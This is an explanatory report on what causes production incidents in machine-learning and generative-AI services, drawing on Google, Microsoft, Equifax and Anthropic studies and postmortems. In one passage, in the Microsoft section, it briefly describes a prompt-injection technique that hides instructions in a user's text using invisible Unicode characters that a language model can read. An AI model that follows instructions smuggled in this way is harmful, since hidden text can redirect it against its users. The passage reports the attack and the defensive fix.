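The earliest of these counts covers one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, a chain of programs that continuously processes new data and updates a model. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of operating such pipelines. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and whether it happened because the pipeline was distributed, meaning that many machines share the work. Most outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being distributed.

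*Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of notes for a Stanford course, reports that 60 of 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36, or 37.5%. McGlohon cites the same research but puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30%, or about 29 outages. McGlohon may be using a stricter test, or one of the figures may be wrong. On either figure, 60% to 70% of the outages had causes that could also occur in a system without a model.

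McGlohon also classes 40% of the outages as inherent to distributed systems. An outage can belong to both categories. For example, a bug might affect how several machines combine their updates to a model's weights. The share of outages in neither category could therefore be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on the overlap.

The typical outage had an ordinary cause. The Stanford notes describe schedulers that ran jobs wrongly and programs that incorrectly joined data from several sources. McGlohon's list includes badly checked rollouts, overload and unexpected interactions between systems.

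The Stanford notes count data-processing problems and mismatches between training and serving as failures specific to machine learning, although both are usually conventional faults rather than results of learned behavior. If Papasian and Underwood classified failures similarly, learned behavior caused fewer outages than the 30% figure suggests.

Machine learning can also contribute indirectly to outages caused by distributed-system failures. *Chapter 1. Introduction*, from an O'Reilly book that Underwood co-wrote, explains that teams often spread long training runs over many machines to avoid hardware failures, and then get distributed-system failures instead.

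Underwood argues more broadly in the talk *SRE for ML* (Underwood, 2021) that once a model is stable, drops in its quality often come from the surrounding systems, such as stalled pipelines or wrong serving settings. This is an experienced engineer's judgment and isn't based on a count. Some apparent AI failures involve no fault in the software or the model. In a fable Underwood (2021) told in another talk, a yarn seller's recommendation model started making "weird" suggestions because the seller's supply chain had broken down and the model couldn't recommend products that were out of stock.

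### Severe incidents at Microsoft

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. The services included the one through which other companies use OpenAI's GPT models. They first collected hundreds of thousands of incidents by searching for the names of AI services, or for words such as "GPT" in incident titles. To study causes, they read only high-severity incidents that had a detailed root cause on record and were not false alarms. They could not publish how many they read because of company policy.

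| Cause | Share of severe incidents | An example they give |
|---|---:|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty GPUs that produce gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Too few copies of a model running during maintenance |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | An upload tool that accepts a malformed dataset |
| External usage | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries that overload a processor |
| Operator error | 12.7% | Expired credentials |

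The study covers nearly four years but mostly reflects the end of that period. Only 3% of the wider collection dates from before GPT-3.5, which the paper places in March 2022, and the number of incidents jumped after GPT-4 appeared a year later.

Two people labelled the incidents independently and agreed closely on the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.930 (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). But they labelled in several rounds and reported the round with the highest agreement, so the figure somewhat overstates how closely they agreed.

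In the wider collection, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other cloud services, and automatic monitors caught the rest. The share was higher for AI partly because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and partly because engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service and users often had to report bad output themselves. The monitors also gave more false alarms for the AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8% for the others. These figures cover incidents of every severity, so they don't show how many of the severe ones the monitors missed.

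*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* examines incidents on a Microsoft platform that runs models such as Meta's Llama. It covers all 156 incidents between April and June 2025 that Microsoft rated 2 or 2.5 on a severity scale from 0 (the worst) to 4. Engineers attributed 94 of them (60%) to the inference engine, 31 (20%) to infrastructure, 25 (16%) to model configuration and 6 (4%) to operations.

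The 60% counts incidents in the inference engine, whether or not a bug caused them. About 40% of the engine incidents were timeouts, and another 29% happened because the engine ran out of memory or some other resource. A timeout can result from a bug, but also from a very long request or from more customers than the machines can serve. For 75 of the 156 incidents, the engineers only watched until the trouble passed, and only 44 needed an urgent change to code or settings.

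The study also breaks the incidents down by error code. Web servers attach a number to each reply, with 200 for success and numbers from 400 upward for errors. The six error codes in the breakdown account for all 156 incidents, so some requests visibly failed in every one. The sample seems to include no incidents in which a server promptly returned fluent nonsense, since those replies would have carried a success code. Monitors or diagnostic tools caught 115 incidents (74%) before customers reported them, but such tools detect error codes more easily than other signs of failure.

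### A scheme with no place for learned behavior

Chen and colleagues' five causes, like the four classes used for the 156 incidents, don't include learned behavior, so they can't show what share of incidents it caused. But the study did record symptoms, and in 10.7% of severe incidents the main one was degraded responses, meaning that the model gave poor or irrelevant answers, sometimes even to simple prompts. The main symptom was a slow or failing service in 49.8% and a failed deployment in 35.7%. In the remaining 3.8%, a content filter let harmful material through or blocked harmless text.

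Some of the degraded responses must have come from conventional faults, such as the faulty GPUs that produced gibberish. But if a model on working machines, with the right settings, gave a terrible answer, the labelers would still have had to choose one of the five causes. They might well have chosen external usage, because Chen and colleagues describe engineers advising customers to rewrite their prompts when "wrong usage" led to unexpected content. Under the counterfactual test, the same answer would count as learned behavior.

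The type of repair is a poor guide to the cause. In another of their cases, an attacker could hide instructions in a user's text by using Unicode characters that are invisible on screen but that a language model can read. Microsoft's engineers added a few lines of code to remove those characters, although the weakness lies at least partly in what the model has learned to do with text. Of the severe incidents, 21.5% were caused by code bugs, but engineers ended only 7.6% with a code fix, and 19.7% ended without any intervention.

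### Bugs in inference engines and agent software

Liu and colleagues counted the causes of bugs in five open-source inference engines, using reports that the engines' developers had closed by December 1, 2024. They put 41% of the cause labels under functionality, meaning errors in the engine's own algorithms and logic. Another 29% concerned the environment, such as an incompatible chip or library version, and 23% concerned configuration. Input and output handling accounted for about 4%, as did resource management.

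Crashes made up 65% of the symptoms and unexpected output 13%. Liu and colleagues classed only 1% as "silent errors", but they use the term narrowly, mostly for cases where a conversion tool writes a broken model file without a warning. If unexpected output is included, up to about 14% of the symptoms were silent failures in the usual sense.

Even 14% is probably too low, because a bug is counted only if someone notices it. In 102 cases the engine generated the wrong tokens, and most of these were obvious because the text was garbled, meaningless, repetitive, or far too long or short. Only 17 reports described output that merely differed between two setups that should have matched. A bug that made a model slightly worse at arithmetic would be much harder for a user to notice, let alone trace to the engine.

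Two studies from 2026 extend these counts to agent software. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* collected 13,602 documented faults from 40 systems and used them to classify faults, symptoms and causes. Of the developers surveyed, 83.8% said the classification covered the faults they had encountered. Some suggested additions, including semantic failures and coordination problems between agents. These are among the failures most likely to involve the model's decisions, so a classification built from software faults may well be weakest there.

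*Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) covers bugs in frameworks, which are ready-made libraries for building agents. The researchers took bug reports that developers had closed as completed and that were linked to a code change, which left 501 to check by hand. They kept a report only if the change repaired the framework's core, and dropped reports that described several bugs at once. These rules are sensible for studying bugs, but they exclude any case in which the framework worked properly and the model chose the wrong action, because there would be no faulty code to repair.

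### Why the percentages don't combine

With several counts available, it is tempting to average them into one estimate. The counts are too different for that.

| Study | What one entry is | Which entries qualify | Causes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papasian and Underwood | An outage of one pipeline | 96 outages over about 15 years | A yes or no on each of two questions |
| Chen and colleagues | An incident in any of Microsoft's generative AI services | High severity, with a detailed cause on record | One, the most prominent |
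| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | An incident on one Microsoft platform | Severity 2 or 2.5 | One, the earliest in the written summary |
| Liu and colleagues | A bug in one of five open-source engines | Closed reports where the engine, not the user, was at fault | Every cause that fits |

If an engineer starts too few copies of a model before a busy morning, requests pile up and time out. Chen and colleagues would probably label this a configuration issue, since it closely resembles one of their examples. Under the rule for the 156 incidents, it would be an engine failure if the written summary began with the timeouts, and an infrastructure failure if it began with the shortage of machines. Papasian and Underwood would presumably have called it a distributed-systems problem. Liu and colleagues would have left it out, because the engine's code had no bug.

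Studies can also use the same word for different things. In the 2025 sample, infrastructure includes wrongly configured deployment templates, which account for about 8 of the 31 infrastructure incidents. Chen and colleagues would more naturally count those as configuration. Moving them would reduce infrastructure from 20% to 15% of the sample and raise configuration from 16% to 21%, making configuration the larger category.

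Severity cut-offs also affect the mix of causes, because some causes tend to produce larger outages. A network failure can stop every model in a region, while a bug in handling one image format affects only the customers who use it. A count of severe incidents will therefore include more network failures and fewer format bugs than a count of bug reports. The 2025 sample has no incidents rated severity 0 or 1, so it can't show what causes the worst ones.

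A smaller problem with the bug study is that Liu and colleagues sampled each engine separately, to get enough reports from all five. vLLM had 48% of the candidate reports but only 31% of the final bugs. The overall percentages therefore describe the sample, and would shift somewhat if each engine were weighted by its number of candidate reports.

Researchers could correct for some of these differences if they had the original incident records, but Microsoft hasn't released them for either study. Chen and colleagues' paper also doesn't give the total number of incidents, so nobody can work out how much weight its percentages should have in an average.

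### Which failures get counted at all

A company's incident records mainly contain problems that its monitors detect and its engineers have to fix, such as outages. Harmful advice that a model gives in a small fraction of conversations usually isn't this kind of problem, since every server is healthy and every request succeeds. If the company deals with such problems at all, a safety team with separate records may handle them.

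Public collections have the opposite bias because they rely on news stories, and a chatbot's shocking answer makes a better story than an hour of slow replies. Journalists rarely see the code, so if a routing bug causes a bad answer, the public record will usually include the answer but not the bug.

An invented example shows how much company records and news reports could differ. Suppose that in one year an AI service has 1,000 conventional faults and 1,000 cases of harm caused by its model's learned behavior. The company records 90% of the faults but only 5% of the harmful behavior. Journalists report 1% of the faults and 10% of the harmful behavior. Even with every case labelled correctly, conventional faults would make up 95% of the cases in the company's records and 9% of those in the news, although the true share is 50%.

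In practice, some causes would also be mislabelled, because diagnosis is difficult even with full access. Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Microservices*, built a small language model service on eight rented machines, deliberately introduced four kinds of fault, and tested 24 automatic methods for locating the cause. Methods that combined several kinds of data did best, while those that relied on tracing each request's path through the system largely failed. Experienced engineers may do better than these methods. But the researchers knew the right answer in advance, which investigators of a real incident never do. The Microsoft studies had to rely on what engineers wrote down at the time or soon afterwards.

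### What share the counts support

At least 60 of the 96 outages in Google's pipeline had causes that were not specific to machine learning. That pipeline is older than today's chatbots and agents, and it may have had unusually good engineers, so the figure is weak evidence about other systems.

Despite the missing label, Chen and colleagues' table gives a rough minimum for the share of severe incidents at Microsoft's services that had conventional causes. The four causes other than external usage account for 85.9% of severe incidents. Bad answers and filter failures were the main symptom in 14.5%. Even if all of those had one of the four conventional labels, at least 71.4% of severe incidents would still combine a conventional cause with a slow service, a failing service or a failed deployment. Learned behavior rarely produces such symptoms. The minimum depends on the labels being right,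 and some of the incidents may reflect a decision to buy less capacity, which is not a fault in the narrow sense. Even so, conventional faults seem to have caused most of the severe outages in these records.

These studies don't show that most AI incidents, or most of the harm from AI, come from conventional faults. An hour of failed requests and a dangerous medical answer would each count as one incident, and the medical answer might not be recorded at all. The studies also don't report how many requests the systems handled, so their percentages don't show how often users encounter faults. Of the two studies that use Microsoft records on causes, one has data only up to February 2024 and the other covers only visible errors on one platform, so the records leave out most of what agents now do.

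To answer the broader question, a study would have to count harmful or wrong outputs as well as outages. Investigators would need the code, the settings and the model so that they could rerun a sample of cases with the software repaired. The study would also have to let them record two causes when both were necessary. Only the companies that run the models have the material to do this.

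## Engineering studies of data pipelines that fail silently

Incident counts include only faults that somebody noticed. Faults in the data that feeds a model are easy to miss, because a model accepts any numbers of the right type and returns an answer. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's engineering practices, Zinkevich warns that silent failures are more common in machine learning than in other software. For example, if a table of input data stops updating, the system adjusts and its results get worse only gradually.

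Most of the evidence on such faults concerns models that rank or score things, such as apps in a store or loan applicants. These models take a list of features and return a number, so it is fairly easy to check whether their inputs are right.

### The argument about hidden technical debt

Technical debt is programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues argued that machine learning systems build up extra debt that ordinary code tools can't detect, because their behavior depends on data as well as code. They all worked at Google and based their argument on experience, not quantitative data. Later evidence supports some of their claims better than others.

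The best-supported warning concerns unstable data dependencies. A model often takes its inputs from another team's software, and that team can change them at any time. Even a correction can cause problems. Suppose a map service overstates every distance by 10%, and a model that predicts delivery times has learned to compensate. If the map team fixes the error without telling anyone, the predicted times become too short. Google engineers writing for O'Reilly describe real outages of a similar kind, in which someone changed the format of a model's inputs without updating the model. Users got less useful suggestions and clicked on fewer of them. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 also began with a change to a database that another program relied on.

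Configuration debt builds up in the settings that determine which features and data a model uses. In one of Sculley and colleagues' examples, a system recorded one feature incorrectly from September 14 to 17, and another feature did not exist before October 7. Anyone who trains a model on data from that period has to know both facts. Configuration caused about a quarter of the severe incidents in Chen and colleagues' study of Microsoft. This supports the general concern about configuration, but the category also includes problems unrelated to data, such as running too few copies of a model.

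Glue code moves data into and out of ready-made machine learning packages. Sculley and colleagues suggest, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that it might make up 95% of a mature system. Code that works in one system can fail when reused in another, as Ariane's alignment routine did. Zinkevich gives an example from Google Plus, Google's former social network. One page ranked fresh posts, so its pipeline discarded old ones. Engineers copied the pipeline for another page where old posts still mattered, and the copy discarded them too.

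Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, show how this kind of code accumulates. They interviewed 18 engineers who kept models running in areas such as finance, chatbots and self-driving cars. One engineer's model kept misidentifying the president of Egypt, whose name has many spellings. Retraining would have meant relabelling the data, so the engineer added a rule that matched similar spellings. Another engineer thought removing such additions was too risky, even after the model had improved, because other parts of the system might fail.

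The evidence is weaker for entanglement, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets all of a model's weights together. For example, a model that estimates house prices from floor area and number of rooms, which usually rise together, gives some weight to both. Removing the number of rooms and retraining the model gives floor area more weight and changes nearly every estimate. The slogan overstates the effect for a model whose weights stay fixed, because changing one input affects only the predictions that use it. The engineer's fear of removing old rules is consistent with entanglement, but it doesn't show how often such changes cause harm.

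There is also little evidence about undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Suppose a marketing team finds a fraud model's scores in a shared log and uses them to choose who gets a discount. When the fraud team changes the scale of the scores from 0–1 to 0–100, the discounts go to the wrong people. Such cases are hard to count because the model's owners don't know about the dependency.

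### A worked example of training–serving skew

Companies often use two programs to prepare a model's inputs. One processes past records in bulk for training, and the other prepares a single record within milliseconds while a customer waits. Training–serving skew arises when the two programs compute the same feature differently.

Suppose a shop uses a small logistic model to estimate the probability *p* that a purchase is fraudulent:

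*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = −4 + 0.01 × (price in dollars).

For a $50 purchase, *z* is −3.5 and *p* is 2.9%. If the serving program sends the price in cents, the model receives 5,000 instead of 50. Then *z* is 46, and *p* differs from 100% by about one part in 10²⁰. Conversely, a model trained on prices in cents would learn a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0.01, and might then receive prices in dollars.

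| Purchase | Correct score | Trained on dollars, receives cents | Trained on cents, receives dollars |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $50 | 2.9% | 100% | 1.8% |
| $900 | 99.3% | 100% | 2.0% |

Neither mistake produces an error message, since 5,000 and 50 are both valid numbers. The shop would soon notice the first, because the model would flag almost every purchase. The second could last for months, because every ordinary purchase would get a believable score of about 2%. Meanwhile, the model would stop catching expensive frauds.

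Google's course for machine learning engineers distinguishes schema skew, where the data arrives in a different form, from feature skew, where the code that computes the features differs. A shop would have schema skew if its payment provider began sending amounts in cents, and feature skew if a programmer forgot to divide by 100.

Language models can have similar mismatches, for example when a host formats prompts differently from the training text, or when the training and inference programs do slightly different arithmetic. Retrieval can also fail this way if software converts a company's documents to vectors with one version of a model and users' questions with another. If both versions produce vectors of the same length, the search will still run, but it may return unrelated documents.

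### How skew differs from a change in the world

A model can also get worse because the world has changed. Skew occurs when the training and serving programs compute different features from the same raw record, such as one purchase. If the two programs agree but thieves have switched to small purchases, the software is working as intended but the model is out of date. Engineers can tell these cases apart by running the same raw records through both programs.

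The two problems have different remedies. Retraining on recent data usually helps when the world has changed. It won't fix skew if the training program still prepares the data correctly, because the new model will learn from amounts in dollars and keep receiving them in cents.

In practice people use the term more loosely. Google's course lists a change in the distribution of live data as a cause of schema skew, which could include a real change in customers' behavior. *Lessons from a Smiling Bot, II*, a post on the personal blog coldattic.info, describes another kind of mismatch, in which the blogger's image model was trained on photographs that were sharper and less noisy than those it received in use. This can arise without a bug or any change in the world, since the training data may have been unrepresentative from the start.

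### Two gains of 2% at Google Play

The best measurement of the harm caused by skew comes from the Google Play app store. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's platform for training and running models, including its data validation tools. When Play moved its ranking system to the platform, engineers compared the serving logs with the training data from the same day. A few features were always present in training but always missing from the logs. The model had therefore learned to rely on information it apparently never received in use. In an experiment on live users, removing this skew raised the rate of app installs from the store's main page by 2%.

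Zinkevich also reports a 2% gain in Play's install rate, but from refreshing a table that had been out of date for six months. This was probably a separate incident from the one in the TFX paper, which Zinkevich co-wrote, because the faults are different even though the figures match.

The TFX result is the stronger evidence because it comes from a controlled experiment, although the paper gives no margin of error. The result is also a success reported by the team that built the tool, so it doesn't show how much a typical company would gain.

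A loss of 2% is very hard to see without such an experiment. If 5% of visitors normally install an app, a 2% improvement raises the rate to 5.1%. By a standard approximation, a test with an 80% chance of detecting this difference needs about 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.001² = 760,000 visitors in each group. Play had over a billion active users, but a small shop could have the same fault for years without being able to measure it. Users would be unlikely to complain either, since they can't know which apps they would otherwise have seen.

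### What engineers told interviewers

The bugs reported to Shankar and colleagues suggest that silent data faults also occur outside Google. Four of the 18 engineers mentioned accidentally flipped labels, which teach a model to treat right answers as wrong. Another found that half the values in one feature had been missing for a "long time". At another company, the value that software filled in for missing data had become corrupted.

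Four engineers mentioned models trained on information that would not be available in use. Baylor and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which the training data accidentally includes the answer, so the model passes its tests easily but fails with real users.

Some of these bugs can be detected because the model does much worse after release than in testing. But engineers can see this only if they soon find out whether the model's predictions were correct, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

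One engineer recalled that someone had swapped two variables in a change to training code. Training accuracy stayed high, and a colleague found the mistake only by reading the code. The engineer believed nothing else would have caught it. That may be too pessimistic, because a small test with a known answer can often expose swapped variables, although someone would have had to think of writing the test.

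Interviews with 18 people can't show how common any of these bugs are, and people tend to remember the strangest ones. Most of the bugs were also specific to the company where they occurred, so a checklist based on the interviews would probably miss many future bugs.

### Equifax's wrong credit scores, 2022

The Google Play faults made app recommendations slightly worse. A similar fault at Equifax, a large US credit reporting agency, affected people's chances of getting a loan. Equifax collects records of debts and payments, computes features from them (which it calls attributes) and sells credit scores to lenders. The fullest public account of the error is in the *Consent Order* (2025) issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator.

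On March 17, 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that ran its scoring models. After the change, the server calculated some date-dependent attributes from a fixed date instead of the current one. Suppose a model counts late payments from the past two years, and the fixed date is one year old. A payment missed 30 months ago would appear to be only 18 months old, so the model would count it, which could lower the score. The scoring formulas worked as intended and would have produced the right scores with the right date, so this was clearly a conventional fault.

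Equifax's own analysis found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores fell by 25 points or more. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), Equifax began investigating on March 22, partly fixed the problem on April 6 and finished on April 8. The error lasted 22 days, 17 of them after the investigation began. Neither document explains why the repair took so long.

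The number of people who lost money is uncertain. About 51,000 people in Pennsylvania received lower scores, as did 76,000 in New York, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025). A lower score matters only if it changes a lender's decision or price. The CFPB concluded that lenders may have offered thousands of people worse terms, and Pennsylvania asserted that lenders had refused credit to some. Equifax denied wrongdoing in the Pennsylvania settlement and neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

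Equifax also sold the incorrect attributes to other companies, which may have used them to calculate wrong scores of their own. The error could spread to these paying customers in much the same way as to undeclared consumers.

The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" on a live scoring server. In response, Pennsylvania required ordinary software precautions, including code review before release and training on keeping test systems separate from live ones. Equifax also paid the state $485,000. According to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, the case that led to its $15 million penalty also covered Equifax's handling of consumers' disputes, so the penalty is a poor measure of what the error cost.

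Code review might have caught the fixed date, but a simple test would have been more reliable. Engineers could have scored the same credit file as of two dates and checked that the ages of its debts changed. A check for impossible values would probably have missed the error, since each wrong value could have been correct for somebody else.

Another Equifax bug from March 2022 shows why fixing the code may not be enough. It duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the bug on April 12 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, it found 10,000 more duplicates, some possibly dating back to January 2020.

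### Defenses and the problem of false alarms

A common defense is a schema, a written description of the expected data that can specify which features must be present, their types and the values they can take. Google's software reports each difference between a dataset and the schema, and suggests a change to the schema that would make the new data acceptable. This helps when a store adds a new product category, but an engineer who accepts the suggestion too quickly can make the schema accept data produced by a bug.

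A schema would catch only some unit errors. If the shop's schema allowed prices up to $10,000, a $900 purchase sent as 90,000 cents would trigger an alarm, but a $50 purchase sent as 5,000 would not. If the schema instead expected cents and allowed up to 1,000,000, prices sent in dollars would never trigger an alarm, because they would all fall well below the limit.

Comparing distributions works better here, because the typical price would fall by a factor of 100. Engineers can also compare a model's average prediction with the average outcome. Sculley and colleagues recommend this check but admit that a model that predicts the average for every case would pass it. The shop's fraud model does almost the same when it receives dollars instead of cents. If about 2% of purchases are fraudulent, it will give nearly every purchase a score of about 2% and look perfectly calibrated on average.

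The most direct protection against skew is to save the features computed in use and train on those. Zinkevich's guide recommends this, according to the quotation on coldattic.info. A less obvious drawback is that the model adapts to any fault in the serving program. If Play had trained only on its logs, the missing features would have been missing from training too. The skew would have disappeared, but the model would still have lacked useful information.

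Almeida, writing on Nubank's engineering blog, describes a method that avoids this problem. The bank logs the features used in each live decision, regenerates training data for the same dates and compares the two. Google's platform also stores the code that transforms the data as part of the trained model, so that training and serving use the same version. This removes one source of skew but doesn't help if the raw data is wrong when it arrives.

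All these checks can raise false alarms. If a team checks 300 features every day and each check raises a false alarm on 1 day in 100, the team will get about 270 false alarms in 90 days. If the data has one real fault in that time, only 1 alarm in 271 will be real. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, developed a method that increased the share of real alarms by an average factor of 2.1 in a case study at a large technology company. In the example above, that improvement would still leave about 1 real alarm in 130.

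One of the 18 interviewed engineers said that about 90% of alerts needed no immediate action, and could remember only one critical alert in years. Another engineer's company was trying to reduce the number of alerts engineers saw by using a second model, which filtered new alerts based on how often engineers had acted on earlier ones of the same type. This would save time, but it might also hide a rare, serious fault if earlier alerts of that type had all been false alarms.

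Baylor and colleagues found that users of Google's platform tended to switch off checks that gave too many false alarms or were hard to understand. The researchers suggest using loose thresholds for a model's quality, since most of the bugs they saw caused dramatic changes, but they acknowledge that they may have missed subtler bugs. A threshold loose enough that engineers don't ignore it could easily miss a 2% loss like the ones at Play.

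Persuading teams to use any checks was also hard. When Google first built a tool to validate models before release, no product team asked for it and few turned it on. Teams could see the work of setting it up more easily than the benefit, and a failed check could leave them serving an old model. They became eager to use it after a failure that it would have prevented. Google then planned to turn validation on by default.

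## Company postmortems of faults in the servers that run models

Server faults that make a chatbot's answers worse can be hard to detect. Most questions have many acceptable answers, so the company has no record of correct ones to check against, and even a good model sometimes gives a bad answer. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made some of its Claude models' answers worse, and the company took weeks to find them. It then published an unusually detailed account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

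Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It sold access directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Customers were supposed to get equally good answers from every kind of chip, but each kind needed its own optimized code, which could have its own bugs.

### Requests sent to the wrong servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers that would let its Claude Sonnet 4 model read up to 1 million tokens at once. On August 5 its router began mistakenly sending some shorter requests to those servers, at first about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers caused many more requests to be misrouted, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

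The postmortem doesn't explain why servers set up for long inputs gave worse answers to short ones. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumes that these servers ran a version of the model that was trained differently. If so, this was still a conventional fault, since Anthropic never meant that version to answer short requests.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages usually went there too. Suppose 1,000 people send 50 messages each and the router misdirects 0.8% of the messages, or 400. If it picks messages at random, about 330 people get one or two worse answers. If it keeps each person on the same server throughout, 8 people get 50 worse answers each and the other 992 are unaffected. The drawback of keeping each user on one version is that the few who get a faulty one are affected much more.

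Anthropic's figures cover many separate sessions over several weeks. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming assistant, during that time had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Misrouting was less common for customers who bought Claude through cloud companies, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, used Claude through Google and reported never noticing a decline.

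### How a model picks its next token

The other two faults affected how the sampler chose each token. Always choosing the most probable token produces boring text (Huyen, 2024), so chatbots usually choose partly at random. But a vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens or more, and thousands of very unlikely ones can together have a noticeable chance of spoiling a sentence.

A common remedy is top-p sampling. The software takes tokens from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic, and ignores the rest. Suppose a user asks whether 91 is a prime number (it isn't, because 7 × 13 = 91), and the model has only five possible first tokens.

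| Token | Model's probability | Chance after a 0.99 cut | Chance if the software loses "No" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No | 90.2% | 90.6% | 0% |
| Yes | 6.0% | 6.0% | 63.8% |
| It | 2.4% | 2.4% | 25.5% |
| Well | 1.0% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| สวัสดี (Thai for "hello") | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

The first four tokens have a combined probability of 99.6%, so the software drops the Thai greeting and divides the other probabilities by 0.996. If a bug then removes "No", the remaining three tokens share the whole probability, and the chance of a wrong "Yes" rises from 6% to 64%, even though the model's own calculation is the same.

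To discard improbable tokens, the software has to identify the most probable ones. Anthropic's models are spread over dozens of chips, so sorting the whole vocabulary means moving data between them. Top-k selection saves time by finding only the *k* most probable tokens. Approximate top-k is faster still because it is allowed to get some of the least likely candidates wrong. With *k* = 4, it could acceptably return the Thai greeting instead of "Well", but it must not lose "No".

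### Thai characters in English answers

On August 25 Anthropic installed a wrong configuration on the TPU servers behind its own API, the interface other programs use to reach Claude. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. If the fault had raised the Thai greeting in the table from 0.4% to 20%, the cut would no longer have removed it, and about one answer in five would have begun in Thai.

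The fault affected the larger Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 models until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. An earlier Anthropic notice, quoted in *30th August 2025* (Willison, 2025), attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to an inference software update that the company had since rolled back. The dates match, so this was probably the same fault. In that case, Anthropic removed it from Opus 4.1 about five days before removing it from Sonnet 4.

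### The workaround that hid a compiler bug

The most complicated fault began with an earlier repair. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, where the model should always pick that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to mixed numerical precision.

Claude's probabilities were 16-bit numbers (bf16), but the TPU's processor works natively with 32-bit numbers. The compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for the chip, therefore converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Steps that should have given the same most probable token could then give different ones.

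In the table, the most probable token, "No", has a probability of 0.902. Near 0.9, the 16-bit format can store only multiples of 1/256, so it rounds 0.902 up to 231/256, or about 0.9023. Suppose one step records the highest probability in 16 bits, and another keeps only tokens whose 32-bit probability is at least that high. The second step would drop "No" because 0.902 is less than 0.9023, although it should always keep the most probable token.

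The compiler's default setting allowed this behavior, so Anthropic changed its own code. On August 26, 2025, it deployed a rewrite to fix the precision problem and removed the December workaround, which it thought was no longer needed. But the compiler's approximate top-k operation had a separate bug. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests the chip handles together) and model configurations, it sometimes returned completely wrong tokens. The workaround had accidentally hidden this bug, much as the Therac-20's protective circuits had hidden a software error that emerged in the Therac-25, which lacked them.

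Even with access to the code, engineers found the bug hard to isolate. According to Anthropic, the bug's effects changed with the operations that ran before or after it, and with whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed the fault in its small Haiku 3.5 model and rolled back the change there on September 4. It rolled back the change in Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing that user complaints were consistent with the bug. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too.

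Many users suspected that Anthropic was deliberately weakening Claude at busy times to save money. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Even under that policy, a bug that depends on batch size could have made answers worse at busy times without anyone intending it, since servers usually form larger batches when more people are waiting.

Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which no longer caused a large slowdown, and moved more of the calculation to 32-bit precision.

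A much simpler fault in token selection affected Agno, a library for building agents. It used to treat a temperature of 0 as unset, because zero counts as "false" in the programming language Python. According to Agno's *Honor temperature 0 on Claude for deterministic output*, the library then silently used Claude's default, which is near 1. In the table's example, a programmer who set the temperature to 0 to get "No" every time would have got "Yes" in about 6% of answers.

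### Why finding the faults took weeks

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the complaints it usually receives. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* mentions similar complaints about Claude in August 2024 and about OpenAI's GPT-4 in late 2023, and Willison notes that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded. By late August, Anthropic had received enough persistent reports to start an investigation.

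User reports were inconsistent because three faults overlapped, each with its own symptoms, and their effects varied by model and platform. One user might see Thai characters while another saw a forgetful assistant and a third saw nothing wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, because the change looked routine and Anthropic had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes.

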